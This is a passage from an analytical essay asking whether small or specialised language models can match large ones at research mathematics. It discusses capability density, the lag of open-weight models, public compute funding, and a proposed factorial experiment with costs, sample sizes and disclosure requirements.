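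Another argument is that specialised training wastes no capacity on irrelevant material. Hong prefers the word "superintelligence" to "AGI" because a system can be superintelligent in one domain, such as mathematics, without being the best at unrelated tasks such as folding laundry. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support the idea that irrelevant text reduces how much useful information a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, models stored up to 20 times less of the useful information that appeared 100 times. But marking each document with its source removed most of the loss, since the models could learn which sources were useful. A developer can therefore avoid much of the waste without giving up general training.

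It is also hard to predict which training text will be useless. Training on Python code seems to help with pure mathematics, though it looks irrelevant. Moshkov and colleagues compared versions of one large model and found that the advantage of training on written proofs had almost disappeared after eight rounds of revision.

### Smaller models reach the same level

Models need fewer parameters every year to reach a given level of ability. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured this by dividing a model's effective size by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to score equally well. If a 4-billion-parameter model scores like a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 3. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every 3.3 months.

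At that rate, 40 billion parameters would be enough to match a given 400-billion-parameter model after about 11 months, and 4 billion would be enough after about 22. The first figure agrees with an August 2025 finding, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. Part of the improvement comes from longer training. Epoch AI also found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022.

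The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows a more recent comparison. The table gives some of the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Model | Released | Parameters (billions) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | May 2023 | 40 | 103.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not published | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | not published | 142.0 |
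| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 35 (3 active) | 144.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | not published | 147.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | not published | 156.6 |

Qwen 3.5 Flash is slightly smaller than Falcon-40B but scored 41 points higher on an index of general ability. It also scored far above GPT-4, and its score falls between those of two closed models released 10 and 12 months earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month as Qwen, scored about 12 points higher than Qwen. Qwen's score has an uncertainty range of 141.0 to 151.4, and the index does not measure research mathematics.

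Storage limits this trend. At two bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model can hold 8 billion bits, so better training cannot make it store the 20 billion bits of theorem statements in the earlier estimate. Density can probably keep rising for skills long after it stops rising for knowledge.

### Does a constant lag ever become a match?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This test favours open-weight models, because they count as having caught up if they score higher in just 5% of resampled comparisons. If an open-weight model must instead have a higher estimated score than the closed model, the lag increases to six months.

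The true lag may be longer still. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. This matters especially in mathematics, where several unreleased models produced the major proofs of 2026. Epoch AI later measured lags of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

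These figures are weak evidence about small models, because many of the leading open-weight models are very large. Tunguz lists several released or previewed in July 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters and Thinking Machines' Inkling with 975 billion. The comparison between Qwen 3.5 Flash and older closed models suggests that small models lag by closer to a year.

A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. If closed models improve by two points a month, a four-month lag means a gap of eight points, and if they improve by four points a month, it means a gap of 16. *Latest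 open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, found that the gap between open models and the American frontier was widening.

How much the lag matters depends on the difficulty of the task. When scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose sharply in 2026, a model a few months behind could have failed on most of the problems the leader solved, then nearly matched the leader's score once the leader had little room left to improve.

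Small models that trail the leading models by a constant lag can therefore catch up only on tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. In a race to solve open problems, they will stay behind unless the leading models stop improving or the small models find a way to improve other than learning from them.

### What mathematicians and developers want to build

Much of the disagreement is about what the models are for. Qu and colleagues conclude from QED-Nano that "task-specialized small models can match or exceed much larger general-purpose systems". Their evidence comes from olympiad problems, which require little knowledge of the literature. They also acknowledge that open systems remain well behind the best closed ones, which were already beginning to help with research. Their practical argument for small models is that extra inference costs less, because the cost per token rises with model size.

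The SAIR Foundation's *Building Open Models for the Mathematical Community* lists the everyday work the foundation is aiming at first: understanding difficult arguments, checking references, exploring examples, writing code and formalising proofs. The foundation plans to publish the models' weights, code and training methods, and to judge them by their reliability, verifiable results and "the cost of sustained use". Small models could do well by those standards. A program can test code and formal proofs, and retrieval can help with references, although understanding a difficult argument may require more knowledge than a small model has. SAIR has not announced how large its models will be.

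Tao has also demonstrated Open Math OS, a platform that gives mathematicians access to open-source models, cloud computing and collaborative tools, according to UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models*. With shared computing, a department can avoid depending on a closed model by using an open-weight one too large for its own machine. However, Kimi K3's failure on the First Proof problems shows that a large open-weight model may still be much weaker than a closed one.

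In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the number theorist Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) calls for publicly funded frontier systems with "substantial public compute behind them". Researchers would have free basic access, and larger projects would apply for teams of agents and more computation. He gives four reasons: data confidentiality, the protection of unpublished ideas, companies' different incentives, and unequal access. As an example of unequal access, he points out that the Navier–Stokes proof came from a model that was not available through any subscription.

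These reasons for public ownership apply equally to small models. The need for scale is an assumption, though a reasonable one for famous open problems, since every language model known to have solved one is either large or of undisclosed size. If small models are good enough, a public laboratory could gain the same independence for far less money.

Even a large model might be affordable. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and, much more speculatively, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rent for $2 an hour, that would cost about $8 million for Kimi K2.5 and $700 million for Grok 4. Koukoulopoulos notes that Canada has committed up to C$1 billion to public supercomputing, and that the EU is offering up to €10 billion for as many as seven large AI computing centres. The training estimates exclude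 staff, failed experiments and the cost of running the model for thousands of researchers. The models behind the proofs of autumn 2026 may also have taken more computation to train.

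## Experiments that would separate size, specialisation and compute

Nobody has yet measured how much size alone contributes to a model's ability to do research mathematics. The best-known comparisons of small and large models changed several other things at the same time:

| Comparison | What differed besides size |
|---|---|
| QED-Nano and Gemini 3 Pro, olympiad proofs | Training, harness, tokens per problem |
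| Pythagoras-Prover-4B and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, Lean | Training data, teachers, about a year of progress in methods |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 and DeepSeekMath-V2, olympiad proofs | Training data, teachers, breadth of training |
| Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, First Proof | Training, harness, web search, money spent |

Even a before-and-after test of a single model can mix two causes. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that a 35-billion-parameter one had written to almost 6,000 questions from new research papers. The small model's score on final-answer questions rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the gain could have come from specialising in mathematics or from being taught by a larger model.

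### One family of models, with everything else equal

A factorial design, which tests every combination of several factors, would separate the effects of size, specialisation and compute. Developers would train one family of models with, for example, 4, 40 and 400 billion parameters on the same 10 trillion tokens. They would then train one copy of each model further on mathematics and another on an equal amount of general material. Without the extra general training, a better score for the specialised copy might be due only to its longer training.

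All six models would try the same unpublished problems in the same harness, with three compute budgets per problem. The largest model could write 1, 100 or 10,000 traces of 20,000 tokens each, depending on the budget. By the 2N rule, the smallest could write a hundred times as many. Each budget would also have to cover checking, since at the largest budget a solution would have to be chosen from the smallest model's million traces. Referees would grade solutions from all 18 combinations of model and budget without knowing which combination had produced each one.

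| Comparison | What it estimates | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes, same version and budget | The effect of size at equal inference compute | $37 million for pretraining |
| General and specialised, same size and budget | The effect of specialisation | $26 million for later training |
| Three budgets, same model | The effect of more inference | $0.1 million for inference |
| Small specialised and large general, same budget | Whether specialisation makes up for size | None |
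| Small model on a larger budget than the large one | How much inference makes up for size | None |

These rough costs assume the same chips as before, at $2 an hour. The later training for each version consists of 500 billion tokens of text and a long run of reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 GPU-hours for one such run on an 8-billion-parameter model, which would cost $200,000 at this price. The estimate assumes that the cost of reinforcement learning rises in proportion to model size.

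About 90% of the training cost is for the 400-billion-parameter model. Training only the two smaller sizes would cost about $6 million, but the experiment would leave out the kind of model that people think research needs.

Giving each model the same training compute, rather than the same text, would require a narrower range of sizes. Otherwise the smallest model would have to process 1,000 trillion tokens, far more than developers are known to have used.

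Referees may be harder to find than money. First Proof brought together thirty expert referees for two days in October to grade 45 solutions, or up to 1.3 person-days per solution. At that rate, running the 18 combinations on 100 problems would produce 1,800 solutions that take about 2,400 person-days to grade, or roughly eleven years of one person's work. Programs can grade final answers and Lean proofs, so the organisers could use referees only for prose proofs at the lowest and highest budgets.

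The problems also have to be new, and later models will need more new ones. Dekoninck and colleagues produce a monthly set of final-answer questions for about $100 in model calls and one day of human review. Their August 2026 set had 57 questions, 25 of them from papers that had resolved an open problem. There is no equally cheap source of unpublished research proofs. Moshkov and colleagues created 200 new problems with an olympiad author but have since published them, so future models may train on them.

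### How many problems the test needs

Suppose the small model's true success rate is 50% and the large one's is 70%. With too few problems, chance could easily hide this difference. By convention, a test should have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist.

If the two systems work on separate problems, each needs

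n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The factor 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.5 and 0.7, the top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so each system needs about 93 problems.

Giving both systems the same problems can reduce this number. Some problems are hard for everyone, and with separate sets one system may be unlucky and get more of them. With a shared set, the paired test applies, so the number needed depends on how often exactly one system solves a problem:

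| Solved only by the large model | Solved only by the small model | Shared problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 15% | 96 |
| 25% | 5% | 57 |
| 20% | 0% | 37 |

In the top row, the two models' results are unrelated, so testing both on the same problems does not reduce the number needed. In the bottom row, the small model solves only problems that the large one also solves, and 37 problems are enough. At ten problems per batch, First Proof would need four batches to reach 37 and ten to reach 93.

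Smaller differences require far more problems. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 problems per system if each system is tested on a separate set. Testing whether specialisation helps small models more than large ones takes about twice as many, because the answer depends on four success rates instead of two.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for deciding how many questions to commission for a new test. In a 164-question example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), comparing models on the same questions and averaging over many attempts reduces the standard error from about 4% to between 1% and 2%. For prose proofs, though, every extra attempt means more work for the referees.

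### What each view predicts

The results would give a curve for each model, with its success rate plotted against the computation spent per problem. People who disagree about small models should expect different curves:

- *Computation can replace size.* The small model starts lower, but the curves meet as the budget grows. This requires the small model to have some chance of solving almost everything the large one can solve.
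- *Size adds something that more attempts cannot.* The small model's curve levels off below the large one's, on every kind of problem.
- *Checking makes the difference.* The curves meet for Lean proofs and for constructions that a program can score, but they stay apart for prose proofs.

Curves can also meet because the test is saturated, so it needs problems that the large model often fails even on the highest budget.

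A gap between the models on prose proofs could arise because the small model never writes a correct proof, or because it writes one but fails to select it. To find out which, the organisers could use the same strong checker to select a proof from each model's attempts. If the gap then closed, the small model's problem was selection. If the gap remained, referees could read a sample of the small model's discarded proofs, although a sample would probably miss a correct proof that occurs once in 10,000 attempts.

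An experiment can set a lower bound on the compute a small model needs to match a large one, but it can't prove that the small model will never do so. If the small model is still behind after a million traces per problem, catching up would take more than that, which may be all a mathematician needs to know.

### Reinforcement learning across model sizes

Parts of this design already exist. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered the widest range of sizes. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems, and then tested them on 500 others. They fitted the results with two formulas:

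log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)  
k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of wrong answers, C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the overall level of errors for each size, and k(N) is the rate at which a model learns. If k were 0.1, ten times as much computation would remove about 21% of the errors. In the second formula, larger models learn faster, but their rate never exceeds K, and a model with N₀ parameters learns at a rate of K/2.

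The measured rate rose with size but levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early in training because it could take more training steps. The same formulas fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that size helps a model learn from rewards, and that the benefit shrinks. However, the problems had final answers, the compute figures left out pretraining, and the models did not come in matched general and specialised versions.

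Khatri and colleagues found a larger advantage for size, but they compared only two models. Their mixture-of-experts model, with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter dense model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its predicted performance ceiling was much higher. The models also differed in design and pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues left the study of how results depend on size to future work.

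Predictions about ceilings also need care when they extrapolate far beyond the measured compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that fitted curves for mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice that amount. A prediction that a small model will catch up after a thousand times more training is therefore little better than a guess.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, came closest to a factorial design, but in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles whose best moves were known. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using four of the model sizes. When each model had one attempt per puzzle, a larger total training budget favoured larger models and spending a larger share of the budget on reinforcement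 learning. For the smallest of the four, the best share rose from 5% to 32%. With 16 attempts, reinforcement learning added little to the larger models, and more pretraining often helped more.

Chess is much narrower than mathematics, and a program can check every move. Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study with a language model trained on mathematics, and more pretraining again led to better results after reinforcement learning. That model came in only one size, so this part did not test the effect of size.

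The same training settings may also not suit every model size. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, mainly to find the best number of attempts per problem. That number depended on the model, the difficulty of the problems and the total compute budget. A fair factorial experiment would have to tune the settings for each model, which could add a lot to the $26 million for later training.

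### Comparisons at equal inference cost

Existing comparisons that give models equal inference resources disagree about small models, partly because they measure those resources differently. When *Kinetics* tested Qwen3 models and counted only arithmetic, every size was the best choice at some budget. When it also counted memory traffic, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion ones even at low accuracy. Once models reached about 14 billion parameters in this family, or 7 billion in another, extra inference became a better use of resources than a larger model.

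Small models lose this advantage because the stored numbers for earlier tokens do not shrink in proportion to the model. For 32,000 tokens, these numbers take up 3.5 gigabytes in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, almost three times the size of the model itself, but only 8 gigabytes in the 32-billion-parameter model. The factorial experiment should therefore report results against both the amount of arithmetic and the measured running cost, because the curves might meet on one scale but not the other.

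*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, whose results favour small models, counts only arithmetic operations when measuring compute. Its 106 models have at most 901 million parameters. Its tasks are simple, such as filling in a blank, and neither paper tests proofs.

### A test of dependence

A separate experiment could test whether small models need large ones to learn from, which the main experiment would not show. Developers could train two copies of the same small model with equal computation. One would train on a larger model's traces and then with reinforcement learning, while the other would learn only from rewards and its own verified solutions. No larger model would choose the second copy's problems or grade its work. Its pretraining text would ideally date from before language models were in wide use, because later text contains their writing.

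In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral reports something close to this test. It trained a 24-billion-parameter model in three ways, using its larger Magistral Medium as the teacher:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's traces only | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.8% | 51.9% |
| Teacher's traces, then reinforcement learning | 70.7% | 62.8% |
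| The teacher itself | 73.6% | 64.9% |

Reinforcement learning alone did about as well as training on the teacher's traces. This contradicts DeepSeek's earlier result, in which R1's traces helped a model of similar size far more than reinforcement learning alone. Small models may depend on teachers less than DeepSeek's result suggested, though adding the traces still raised Mistral's scores by 5 and 11 points. The version without traces also had some help from another of Mistral's larger models, which helped select the training problems.

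Very small models may depend more on what they copy. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning did not significantly improve models with under a billion parameters that had already been trained thoroughly on reasoning data. It suggests that such models often lack the capacity to improve on what they have copied.

### A test of knowledge

A second extra experiment would show how much of a small model's disadvantage comes from not knowing the literature. The small and large models would try the same problems under three conditions:

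1. No access to papers.
2. Search over all the literature published before the test.
3. The exact papers that the human proof cites, placed in the model's input.

The large model needs the same access, since papers might help it as much as they help the small one. If the gap between the models closed with search, the cause was missing knowledge, and a department could fix it with a good library. If the gap closed only when the models were given the right papers, the small model could use theorems but not find them. If the gap still remained, that would suggest another cause, such as weaker reasoning or too little practice with the theorems. Adding a short sketch of the proof, as Hasan and colleagues did, would show whether the small model lacked the main idea.

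MathArena can't run this test with its present questions, because they come from public papers and a search could find the answers. Unpublished problems would avoid this, but each new condition would add 200 solutions (two models on 100 problems), or about 270 days of grading at First Proof's rate.

### What laboratories would have to disclose

Outsiders can run all these experiments on open models, but including the strongest closed models would require their owners to disclose:

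- the total and active parameters of each model;
- the amount of training text and the date on which it ends;
- any other models that wrote training traces, chose problems or graded attempts;
- the computation used in each stage of training;
- the tokens used on each test problem, including hidden reasoning, parallel attempts and failures.

A single total for training compute is not enough, because two developers could report the same total after giving their models very different amounts of training. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compared models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters at equal reinforcement learning budgets. They recommend separately reporting the compute used to write attempts, update the model and score the results. For the 3-billion-parameter model, updates took about 72% of the budget in the best runs with simple rewards, but about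 44% when another model did the scoring.

DeepSeek has disclosed some of this information. Khatri and colleagues cite its figure of 100,000 GPU-hours for one model's reinforcement learning, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A company that wants to keep its models' sizes secret could give the figures to the test's organisers in confidence, or publish only the ratio between the active parameters of two of its models. That ratio would be enough to compare the two models at equal compute by the 2N rule.
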